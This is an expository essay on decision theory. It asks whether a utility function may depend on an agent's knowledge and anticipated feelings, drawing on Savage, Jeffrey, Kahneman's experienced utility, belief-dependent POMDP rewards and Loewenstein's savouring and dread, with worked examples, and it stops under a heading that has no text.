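# Utility that depends on state, knowledge and action, and whether anticipated experience may count in it

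## What does a utility function take as its input?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard version, expected utility theory, represents what the agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

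In this scheme, an agent's knowledge determines the probability it assigns to each outcome. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it would be, and that number stays the same whatever the agent learns. Some familiar preferences do not fit this scheme easily. People look forward to a holiday for months or dread an operation for weeks, and these feelings make their lives better or worse before the event happens. Many would also rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have therefore asked whether utility may depend on what an agent knows, expects to feel or has already felt.

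### States, acts and outcomes

In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The *states* are the facts that matter to the decision but that the walker does not choose, in this case whether it rains. The *acts* are the walker's options. Each combination of an act and a state produces an *outcome*, and the walker attaches a utility to each outcome.

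| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it yields 5 in either weather, so the walker should take it. In general, where b(s) is the probability of state s and u(s, a) is the utility of performing act a in state s,

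EU(a) = Σ b(s) × u(s, a),

with the sum running over all the states. The formula supposes that the act does not affect which state obtains, as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. It also treats utility as a function of a state and an act, where the table has outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the justification: in a well-made table the act and the state together determine the outcome, so the pair and the outcome have the same utility.

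The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds getting wet a little less, and the utilities are 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and unencumbered. The outcomes rank as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is now the better choice. Only the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no decision.

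### Prizes in lotteries

If the sizes of utilities matter, we need a way to measure them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave one in 1944, developing an earlier suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In their theory, utility attaches to the prizes in lotteries, and preferences between lotteries reveal how large it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until the two options seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

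The method works only if the agent's preferences between lotteries are consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that four axioms are enough. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C (transitivity). If it ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to it as the middle one (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how it ranks them (independence). When preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function on the prizes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

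Of the axioms, independence matters most for what follows. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous case against it in the early 1950s. In the version below, someone draws a ticket at random from a hat holding a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
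| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Lotteries 1 and 2 differ only on the first 34 tickets, and lotteries 3 and 4 differ in the same way. The last 66 tickets are the common third gamble, which pays $2,400 in the first pair and nothing in the second. By independence, anyone who prefers lottery 2 to lottery 1 must also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3. Many people instead choose lottery 2 from the first pair and lottery 3 from the second. A common explanation is that winning nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for sure. In the second pair, both lotteries carry some risk of winning nothing, so the slightly higher risk in lottery 3 seems worth accepting.

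On that explanation, the $0 on ticket 1 is not quite the same prize in lottery 1 as in lottery 3, because what the loser passed up affects how bad it is to get $0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore notes that the choices violate independence *given* the description of the prizes as sums of money. Much of the dispute over anticipation and the axioms is about whether one may redescribe the prizes to include such feelings.

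Von Neumann and Morgenstern also make a less conspicuous assumption that bears on anticipation. They let a lottery have further lotteries as prizes, and they treat any such compound lottery as equivalent to the single-stage lottery with the same overall chances. A draw whose prize is a ticket for a second draw next month therefore counts as the same option as one draw with the same final odds, and a month of hope in between makes no difference to its value.

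### Consequences as states of the person

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries specify the probability of each outcome, which is seldom known in real decisions. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, instead derived both probability and utility from preferences among acts. He defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. In his example, five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, is still in its shell. Breaking it into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and to no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash.

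Savage defines a consequence broadly, as anything that may happen to the person, including loss of money, the approval of friends or the will of God. He suggests calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". Under this definition, they can include hope, dread and relief. The restrictions come from his axioms. Under his third postulate, which bears most directly on knowledge, learning that some event has occurred can neither create a preference between two consequences nor reverse one.

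Savage discusses an apparent counterexample to the postulate. A person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both, and prefers the bathing suit. If they learned that the picnic would not be near water, they would prefer the racket. Savage replies that consequences, in his sense, are such things as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everybody else swims, and that owning a bathing suit is not one. The news changes which consequences the person can expect, but not how they rank them.

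The reply works for the picnic, but it relies on describing a consequence more fully whenever knowledge seems to alter its value, until knowledge no longer does. This is easy with swimming and tennis but harder when the agent's own knowledge must be added to the description, because Savage's theorem also requires preferences over acts that attach any consequence to any state. Some of those acts would attach a consequence such as "not knowing whether it will rain, and worrying about it" to states in which the agent does know.

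Savage still had a good reason to want the postulate, because he infers an agent's beliefs from its bets. If someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, he concludes that they think heads more likely. The inference fails if the prize is worth more in one state than in the other. Someone who would rather win an umbrella if it rains than if it stays dry may still think rain improbable. Savage's theory requires the two "dry but encumbered" cells of the walker's table to have the same utility because they contain the same consequence, but the plain form u(s, a) could give them different utilities.

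Savage's theory also leaves out time. His agent decides once and for all on a plan that covers every contingency, and Savage calls acts and decisions timeless. He concedes that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. The idealisation also creates a problem for representing anticipation, because the model has no separate place for the period between choosing and finding out, when people hope and worry.

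### Knowledge, belief and updating

In both theories, then, the agent's beliefs concern the states and its desires concern the outcomes. Under the corresponding rule for learning in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, new information changes an agent's choices by changing its beliefs, not its tastes.

An agent's *knowledge base*, K, is everything it holds true at a given time. One can represent it as the set of states the agent still considers possible. The agent knows everything relevant when the set has one member and nothing when it contains every state. A *belief state*, b, is a probability distribution over the states that gives zero to those the agent has ruled out.

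The agent uses Bayes' rule to update b on new evidence. It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a forecaster tells the walker that the day will be dry, and says this before 80 per cent of dry days and 30 per cent of wet ones. The product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for rain and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for no rain, so the new probability of rain is 0.18/0.50, or 0.36. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.64 × 10 = 6.4, and the walker should leave it. The forecast has changed the decision without changing any utility in the table.

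The same separation appears in knowledge representation, the branch of computer science that encodes knowledge in formal languages. In *An epistemic logic for modeling decisions in the context of incomplete knowledge*, Marković, Vandevelde and colleagues (2023) define a "decision utility function" that scores pairs of a possible world and a decision, just as u(s, a) does. Their running example is a system that must greet someone as Mr, Mrs or Ms. If it knows that the person is a man but not whether he is married, two worlds remain possible. "Mr" scores 1 in both and the other greetings score 0, so the system can choose without probabilities by comparing the worst score of each option. The system's knowledge determines which worlds it compares, but doesn't change the scores. Marković and colleagues object to this arrangement, partly because the scores have no clear meaning until someone adds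 a rule for combining them across worlds.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

So far utility has been a measure of preference, but the word originally meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham used it that way in 1789, and nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons kept that usage. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates the two ideas. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which an observer infers from what people choose. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts.

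They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and two toasters. One toaster works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His decision utilities for them are therefore equal, although his experienced utilities are far apart.

Economists dropped the older notion because nobody can observe another person's pleasure, and because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them anyway, so choices already contain the information. Kahneman and colleagues dispute both reasons. Reports of pain and pleasure vary with the stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from person to person, much as reports of warmth or loudness do. People with normal memories also misjudge their own experiences. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients,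 Redelmeier and Kahneman randomly chose half to have the instrument left in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute added to their total discomfort, but for many it was milder than what came just before, and the group as a whole rated the procedure as less bad than the other half did. In other experiments, people asked to pick an episode to repeat generally chose the one they remembered as better, even when it contained more discomfort.

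Results of this kind led Kahneman and colleagues to subdivide experienced utility. *Instant utility* is the feeling of the moment, *remembered utility* is a later judgment of a whole episode, and *total utility* is the sum of instant utility over the episode. *Predicted utility* is a belief about how an experience will feel, and an agent that counts its future feelings in a decision has to rely on such beliefs. They can be systematically wrong. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), people underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to.

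The distinction does not imply that pleasure is all that matters, and Kahneman and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that it is. Experience can be one of the things an agent cares about, alongside friendship or knowledge. It is then one of the inputs to decision utility. The agent's function takes in how things feel, or will feel, and returns a number that also reflects everything else the agent values.

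### Three additions to u(s, a)

The simple function u(s, a) has no separate argument for the agent's knowledge or experience, and one can extend it in three ways. The first is to add present knowledge, which gives u(s, K, a). If two people take the same walk without an umbrella on the same dry day, the one who knew it would stay dry may have the better walk.

The second candidate is expected experience. The agent's present utility then depends on what it expects to feel later, as when a walker enjoys the morning less because she is thinking about the soaking to come. Expectations depend on what the agent knows, so a utility function that includes expected experience usually includes knowledge too. It also requires an account of how a later feeling contributes to the value of the present.

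The third is past experience. Someone who got soaked in the rain last week may mind another soaking more than someone who stayed dry, or may just be glad that last week is over. This is formally the easiest of the three to accommodate, because a full description of the state can include the agent's history. It is harder to say whether a pain that has already ended should affect what the agent prefers now.

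## How can what an agent knows enter its utility?

The walker in the umbrella example uses her knowledge only to judge the chance of rain. A designer can also write rules that lead directly from what an agent knows to what it should do. Or the agent may care about its own knowledge, so that its utility has the form u(s, K, a). These three arrangements are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same action in the same situation. They differ in how the agent treats information it cannot use.

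### Knowledge as a source of probabilities

Simeone (2026) shows in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that, in the standard arrangement, an agent that has updated its probabilities on an observation can discard everything else, including the observation itself, and still choose as well as before. Two agents who share the utility function u(s, a) and reach the same probabilities from different evidence therefore assign the same value to each action.

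Information has value in this arrangement because it can change what the agent does. Half the time, the forecaster from the umbrella example announces a dry day, which raises the value of leaving the umbrella to 6.4, so the walker leaves it. The other half of the time, the forecaster announces rain, the chance of rain is 0.84, and leaving the umbrella is worth only 1.6, so she takes it for a utility of 5. Before hearing the forecast, she can expect 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.7. She can expect only 5 without it, so the forecast is worth 0.7 to her.

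If she has lost her umbrella, the same forecast is worth nothing. Her average is 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 4 if she hears it and 4 if she doesn't.

### Rules that lead from knowledge to decisions

Marković and colleagues define an *epistemic decision function* as one that takes a set of possible worlds and returns a decision. In their greeting example, it can map the set containing "single man" and "married man" to "Mr". The function may be partial, meaning it returns no decision for some sets.

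The *maximin* rule, which chooses the option with the best worst score, also gives "Mr" here. Marković and colleagues prove that any rule that aggregates scores over the worlds the agent considers possible, and then picks the best option, defines an epistemic decision function. An ordinary decision table also defines one, although it returns an answer only when the agent considers only one world possible. They leave open how to derive a utility function, and a rule for using it, from an epistemic decision function.

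The two approaches can give different results when the system knows that it is greeting a woman but not whether she is married. "Ms" scores 1 if she is single and 0 if she is married, "Mrs" scores the reverse, and "Mr" scores 0 in both cases. Each greeting's worst score is 0, so maximin cannot exclude even "Mr". A designer could fix this by giving "Ms" half a point when the woman is married. Marković and colleagues object to such repairs because a tiny change in the desired behaviour can force a redesign of the scores. With an epistemic decision function, the designer adds a rule that a woman of unknown marital status is greeted as "Ms".

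Their rules therefore refer explicitly to what the system knows. The rule for "Mr" requires the system to know that the person is a man, and does not depend on marital status. Partial knowledge can also be enough. In most countries people can marry only if they are not already married, and a system that knows someone is either divorced or widowed knows that they meet this condition. A common workaround in decision tables is to add "unknown" to the possible values of marital status. Marković and colleagues point out that this mixes facts about the person with facts about the system's knowledge. It also leaves no way to record "divorced or widowed".

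An epistemic decision function picks an option without measuring how much better it is than the others. The greeter's rules, for example, do not determine how much trouble it should take to find out whether the woman is married. Utility of the form u(s, K, a) measures how much better one option is than another, but the form is so permissive that it can reproduce any epistemic decision function, by assigning 1 to the action the function picks for each K and 0 to every other action. Adding K to the utility function therefore explains nothing until one specifies how value varies with K.

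### A test for knowledge-dependent utility

Suppose we represent the agent's knowledge by its belief state b. The expected utility of an action a is then

W(b, a) = Σ b(s) × u(s, b, a).

When utility depends on what the agent knows, the belief state appears twice in the formula for expected utility, once as the weights in the average and once inside the utility function. In the ordinary formula it appears only as the weights, so the expected utility of a fixed action is *linear* in the belief state. If one belief state is the average of two others, the action's expected utility under it is the average of its expected utilities under those two.

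Linearity determines what an agent will give for information it cannot act on. Before making an observation, the agent does not know which belief state it will end up in. But if it updates by Bayes' rule, its possible later belief states average out to its present one, when weighted by how likely it is to reach each of them. The walker's chance of rain will become 0.36 or 0.84 with equal probability, and the average of those is the 0.6 she starts with. If W is linear, its average value after the observation equals its value now, and the agent expects neither to gain nor to lose. The intrinsic value of an observation is

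Σ Pr(o) × W(b_o, a) − W(b, a),

where b_o is the belief state after observing o. This is zero for every observation if W is linear in b. If W is strictly *convex*, so that its value at an average of two belief states is lower than the average of its values, any observation that may change the agent's beliefs is worth having for its own sake. If W is strictly *concave*, the inequality runs the other way and the observation does harm.

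The action has to stay fixed in this test. An ordinary agent who can respond to what it learns takes the maximum of several linear functions, and that maximum is always convex. This is why the forecast was worth 0.7 to the walker while she still had her umbrella, even though her utility did not depend on her knowledge.

A patient has a 0.3 chance of having an untreatable illness. Her utility is 1 if she is well and 0 if she is ill. She could take a conclusive test, but the result would not change what she does. If she feels no dread, her expected utility is 0.7 with or without the test. Suppose instead that dread lowers her utility by an amount that depends on the probability p she assigns to being ill, and that this loss is 0.4 when she is certain she is ill. If she takes the test, she has a 0.7 chance of learning that she is well, with utility 1, and a 0.3 chance of learning that she is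 ill, with utility −0.4, so her expected utility is 0.58. If she doesn't take it, her expected utility is 0.7 minus the loss from dread at p = 0.3.

| Cost of dread | Expected utility without the test | Expected utility with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × √p | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 × p | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.4 × p² | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.08 |

With the square root, small risks lower her utility disproportionately. A 1 per cent chance of illness lowers it a tenth as much as certainty would, and a 30 per cent chance more than half as much. She does well to take the test, because it will probably remove a large burden. With the square, a 30 per cent chance lowers her utility only 9 per cent as much as certainty would. She can live with the doubt fairly comfortably, and the test might replace it with the far worse certainty that she is ill.

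When dread is proportional to p, the patient is indifferent to the test even though her beliefs affect how well her life goes. Her expected utility is 1 − 1.4p. A patient who feels no dread, but for whom being ill is worth −0.4, has the same expected utility at every p, so we cannot tell them apart by whether they choose to learn. Utility can therefore depend on knowledge even when W is linear. If W is non-linear, the agent cannot just be averaging a fixed u(s, a).

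An agent that does not average utilities can also produce a non-linear result. Simeone describes a risk-averse agent that rates an action by its *value-at-risk*, the highest level of utility the agent can count on with some chosen probability. Suppose the patient feels no dread but wants a level she can count on with a probability of 0.8. Her chance of being well is only 0.7, so she rates her situation at 0. As her chance of being well rises past 0.8, the rating jumps to 1. The rating is non-linear even though her utility function depends only on states and actions. The same is true of maximin. Using the test as evidence of knowledge-dependent utility therefore requires some reason to think that the agent maximises expected utility.

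The patient's dread lowers her utility by the same amount whether or not she is ill. The effect of knowledge can also depend on the state. A guest who assigned probability p to a surprise party might get utility 1 − p if it takes place and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected utility is then p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3. Telling her whether the party will happen reduces this to zero either way, because she won't be surprised if it happens and will have nothing to enjoy if it doesn't.

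### Knowledge over time

An agent that acts repeatedly needs, for each time t, a knowledge base K_t that represents what it holds true at that time. After the agent takes an action and makes an observation, K_{t+1} contains every state that the action could have produced from some state in K_t and that is compatible with the observation.

The usual model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which the state changes from step to step and the agent sees only indirect signs of it. In 2010 Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, gave the update in its standard form. If the agent has belief state b, takes action a and observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

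b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o in state s′. The sum over the old states s gives the probability of s′ before the observation. The rest of the formula updates that probability by Bayes' rule, where Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of observing o.

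Suppose our patient puts off testing for a year, during which a healthy person has a 10 per cent chance of falling ill and nobody recovers. Her chance of being ill rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. She then has a scan, which is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones. A positive result raises her chance of being ill to about 0.73, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.07.

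Knowledge can also lapse without being forgotten. If a patient's conclusive test comes back clear, her knowledge base that day is {well}. A year later it is {well, ill}, because the result no longer settles her present condition. If utility has the form u(s_t, K_t, a_t), where t is the moment, her dread changes with her knowledge base. A test in spring can relieve her from then on, but it doesn't change how bad the previous winter was.

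### Rewards for reducing uncertainty

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent receives a reward r(s, a) at each step, which serves as its utility for that step. Since the agent does not know the state, it evaluates an action by the expected reward Σ b(s) × r(s, a), which is linear in the belief state b. The ρPOMDP (rho-POMDP) of Araya-López and colleagues has the same states, actions and observations, but its reward can be any function ρ(b, a) of the belief state and the action, linear or not. The patient's expected utility W(b, a) is one such function.

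They had practical tasks in mind, such as surveillance, in which an agent keeps watch over an area indefinitely. In one of their examples, an agent has to find out where an object is hidden. It can succeed without seeing the object, by searching every location but one. No single state or action marks this success, because what has changed is the agent's knowledge. One could define the state to include the agent's whole history, but the number of possible histories quickly becomes unmanageable.

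A common way to reward knowledge is to use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. Araya-López and colleagues turn it into a reward by subtracting it from its maximum:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ b(s) × log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose the object is in one of four cupboards, all equally likely. The reward is 0 at the start, about 0.42 after the agent finds one cupboard empty, 1 after two and 2 after three, when only one possibility remains. A designer can also combine such a measure with ordinary costs, for instance by charging the agent for every cupboard it opens.

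Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is only ever a means to an end, so any well-posed problem must have an ordinary POMDP formulation. They reply that designers sometimes separate the task of gathering information from the task of using it, especially when nobody can tell in advance what a search will find or how to respond. This is a good defence of the model, but they concede much of the objection, because the reward for certainty is a proxy for later uses that the designer has not specified. The patient's dread, by contrast, is bad for her whether or not anybody ever uses the test result. The same mathematics covers both cases, so a belief-dependent reward in a model does not show that knowledge matters for its own sake.

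Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, so is the value of acting optimally from any belief state. Existing methods for computing good plans then need only small changes, because the maximum of a set of linear functions can approximate a convex reward as closely as one likes. Convexity suits an agent that seeks information, such as the patient whose dread varies with the square root of p. It excludes the patient whose dread varies with the square of p, because her expected utility is concave.

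Later methods removed this restriction. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, plan by simulating possible futures, which works for any function ρ. Their simulations have to follow several states at once, because the agent's belief cannot be worked out from a single state. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, considers tasks in which the aim may be to increase uncertainty, such as controlling a system while protecting privacy. One of his rewards is the distance between the belief state and the uniform distribution, in which every state is equally likely. This reward is higher when the agent is more certain, and giving it a minus sign rewards uncertainty instead.

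Molloy's method requires only that the reward not change too steeply as the belief state changes. He proves that the value of acting optimally then doesn't change too steeply either, so a planner that knows this value at some belief states can bound it at nearby ones. For tasks without a fixed end, earlier results of this kind held only if the agent discounted each further step by more than half. Molloy's result holds for any amount of discounting, which matters because most applications discount the future much less than that.

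### Agents for whom information is only a means

Elsewhere in computer science and economics, information is usually valuable because it improves later choices. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1993), in *Elements of a Utilitarian Theory of Knowledge and Action*, described agents that weigh exploring against acting according to what they know and how urgent the situation is. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give a recent version for an agent that is unsure what causes what. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, which are sets of equations that determine some variables' values from those of others. An action consists of setting some variables and observing some, and utility depends only on the variables' values. The value of an action is its expected immediate utility plus the discounted value of choosing well afterwards with updated beliefs.

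Such an agent may accept a worse result today in order to learn something that will improve its later choices. If it expects to learn nothing, it takes the best immediate result. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they are certain the sun would not rise without it. They expect a utility of 9 from a day with the ritual and 0 from a day without it. If they thought the sun might rise anyway, skipping one morning to find out could be worthwhile, because they might then drop the ritual for good. But since they are certain, they see nothing to learn and continue forever. Any comfort or fear their conviction causes does not affect the calculation, because the only variables besides utility are the ritual and the sunrise.

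In an extension of the model, the agent suspects that its beliefs may be incomplete and assigns a separate number to the prospect of learning something it could not have foreseen. Halpern and colleagues define this number as the agent's best guess at the discounted future utility that would follow a complete change of view. So although it might look like curiosity, the number still measures what the discovery would lead to.

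The tribe also shows a weakness in rewarding low entropy. Its members are certain of something false, but entropy measures only how certain they are, so an agent with their beliefs would receive the maximum reward every day. The agents in a POMDP avoid this problem because, by assumption, they know the correct transition and observation probabilities, so growing confidence tends to go with being right. Without that assumption, a designer who wants to reward knowledge has to check the agent's beliefs against the actual state.

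### Jeffrey's desirability

Where Savage gave beliefs and desires different objects, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), applied both to the same things, namely propositions. The *desirability* of a proposition is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. As Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains, it is an average over the different ways in which the proposition could be true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

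Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B).

Desirability therefore changes with the agent's probabilities. "I leave the umbrella" can be true in rain or in dry weather. Its desirability is the walker's expected utility from leaving it, which the favourable forecast raised from 4 to 6.4. If we identify utility with desirability, her utility seems to depend on what she knows.

To separate the two influences, Schwarz considers complete possible worlds, which are descriptions so specific that each can be true in only one way. This leaves nothing to average over, so the desirability of a complete world does not depend on the agent's probabilities. He calls these desirabilities the agent's *basic values*, V(w). The desirability of any proposition A is the average of the basic values, weighted by the probability of each world given A: Des(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A). The forecast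 changed the probabilities in this sum but not the basic values.

Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, uses Jeffrey's terms to distinguish a *doxastic* change in desirability, which comes from a change in belief, from a *valuational* one, which comes from a change in the values of worlds. The walker's change is purely doxastic. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree on this division, though they disagree over how to revise the probabilities when supposing that one performs an act. Desirability in Jeffrey's sense is thus a form of expected utility and depends on belief in the ordinary way. *The kinematics of belief and desire* goes further and develops models in which preferences can change as a matter of judgement, rather than mechanically from fixed desires and new information.

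Jeffrey's choice of scale can obscure this division. He set the desirability of a tautology, a proposition that is true in every world, at zero. For the patient without dread, a tautology would otherwise have a desirability of 0.7, so on Jeffrey's scale being well is worth 0.3 and being ill −0.7. Once she learns that she is well, being well drops to 0 and being ill to −1. Both values fall by the same amount, so the difference between them is still 1. Only the zero point has shifted, which affects no decision.

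Belief would have a more direct role if desiring something were the same as believing it to be good. David Lewis argued in 1988 that decision theory rules this out except in trivial cases. Collins replies that Lewis's argument depends on how the agent revises its beliefs when supposing that a proposition A is true. Lewis assumed the ordinary method, which discards the worlds where A is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Collins prefers *imaging*, which moves the probability of each world where A is false to the most similar world where A is true. He shows that, with imaging and in a simplified setting where every world is either good or not, the desirability of A equals the agent's probability that the most similar world where A is true is good. Even so, learning does not change which worlds are good.

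Lewis's argument also assumes *Invariance*. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* describes this as the assumption that a proposition's desirability does not depend on whether it is true, and says that Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies it. In Collins's formulation, learning that A is true does not change the desirability of A. The patient whose dread varies with the square of p violates this if worlds record only her health. Being ill is worth about −0.04 to her while she thinks it has a probability of 0.3, and −0.4 once she knows she is ill.

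But a complete world can record both her health and what she believes while she waits to find out. Her choice then involves four kinds of world, each with a fixed basic value.

| | Well (0.7) | Ill (0.3) | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the test | 1 | −0.4 | 0.58 |
| She does not | 0.964 | −0.036 | 0.664 |

Jeffrey's formula now gives the same preference for ignorance as u(s, K, a) did, although none of the basic values depends on her probabilities. Her utility depends on her knowledge if the states describe only her health, but if they also describe her beliefs, it is a function of state and action alone.

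## How can anticipated experience count in present utility?

So far the patient's dread has been an amount to subtract from her utility. A fuller model has to specify when she feels it and what it depends on. Dread is an *anticipatory feeling*, one she has now about a possible future. Regret over a decision is usually an *anticipated feeling*, one the agent predicts it will have later. Both can influence a choice, but they enter the calculation in different places:

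V(a) = f(b, a) + Σ b(s) × [u(s, a) + g(s, a)].

Here f is the value of the feelings the agent has while it waits, which depend on its belief state b. The value of the later feelings, g, is inside the average because the agent will have them only in some states. Suppose regret after a soaking would lower the walker's utility by a further 1, and worry about a 60 per cent chance of rain lowers it by 0.5 during the morning. Before counting these feelings, leaving the umbrella was worth 4 to her. Regret reduces this by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, since she will feel it only if it rains. Worry reduces it by the full 0.5, since she worries even if it stays dry. The total is 2.9.

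Regret of this kind fits the ordinary form u(s, a), because the state and the act determine it. Other later feelings also depend on what the agent believed earlier. For example, the same pay rise can delight someone who expected nothing and disappoint someone who expected twice as much. For these feelings, g must also take b as an argument.

Predictions about oneself can also change the value of an ordinary outcome. In *The value of foresight* (2011), a simulated agent has a hunger level from 0 to 4 and finds an amount of food from 0 to 4. Its utility from eating is the smaller of the two numbers, divided by 4. By the same formula, a dessert of size 4 is worth 1 to a diner whose hunger is 4, but 1/4 after the meal has reduced their hunger to 1. A diner who orders dessert before the meal should use the value of 1/4, because the dessert comes afterwards. Hunger changes the value of the food,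 whereas the paper treats predicted dread, guilt and regret as outcomes with values of their own.

A feeling can be both anticipatory and anticipated. If the patient decides in March to take a test in May, she can predict the dread she will feel in April. The models below therefore assign each feeling to the period in which the agent has it, and make it depend on the agent's beliefs in that period.

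### Savouring and dread

Economists once assumed that looking forward to something gives utility. Bentham listed the pleasures and pains of expectation, and Jevons thought "anticipal pleasure" explained much of why people store up goods. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, brought the idea back into the theory of choice over time. He calls the pleasure of anticipation *savouring* and the displeasure *dread*.

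In his model, an agent knows for certain that it will consume something from time T onwards, for a duration L, and that this will give it utility U at each moment. At an earlier time t, its utility from anticipation is

A(t) = (α/δ) × U × (1 − e^(−δL)) × e^(−δ(T − t)).

The parameter α measures how vividly the agent can imagine the event, and δ measures how quickly anticipation weakens the further away the event is. Someone with a low δ savours or dreads even events far in the future. Anticipation is stronger for longer and more intense experiences, and it rises ever faster as the date approaches. Jevons had similarly described the anticipation of a holiday as growing slowly at first and peaking on the eve of departure.

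To value the whole episode, the agent adds up its utility from anticipation until T and from consumption afterwards, discounting both at an ordinary rate r. In the standard theory an agent with a positive r wants every pleasure immediately. In Loewenstein's model, delay makes the consumption less valuable but gives the agent time to savour it. Some delay is worthwhile if

(α/δ) × (1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL).

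The left side is the savouring gained from the first moment of delay, and the right side is the loss from discounting, both as multiples of U. The condition reduces to α > r for a very brief pleasure and to α > δ for one that lasts indefinitely. Loewenstein assumes that δ is larger than r, since people save for a retirement they do not yet savour, so a brief pleasure meets the condition more easily than a lasting one.

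Suppose r is 0.01 per day, δ is 0.2 and α is 0.1, and a very brief treat is worth 1 if the agent has it today.

| Days until the treat | Value of the treat itself | Value of savouring it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 1.13 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The best wait is about ten days. An economist who saw only the totals might conclude that the agent has a negative discount rate for the near future, although it discounts every kind of utility at a positive rate. Loewenstein warns that estimates of discount rates will be too low if they ignore anticipation, especially when the outcome is fleeting or easy to imagine.

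For a brief pain, all the signs are reversed. A pain ten days away is 31 per cent worse than the same pain today, and postponing it is an improvement only if the delay is longer than about six weeks. This matches how Loewenstein describes people's behaviour about dental visits. They put off the visit for as long as they can, but when a reminder card sets a deadline, they ask for the first available appointment.

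The model also gives the agent a reason to keep postponing the treat, because when the tenth day comes, the treat is again worth most ten days later. Loewenstein compares this to children who hoard their Hallowe'en sweets until the sweets are stale. He suggests that most people eventually consume what they savour because they can only savour something they believe they will consume. Someone who has just broken a plan to open the good wine may not believe the next plan, and so cannot enjoy looking forward to it.

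### When the news comes

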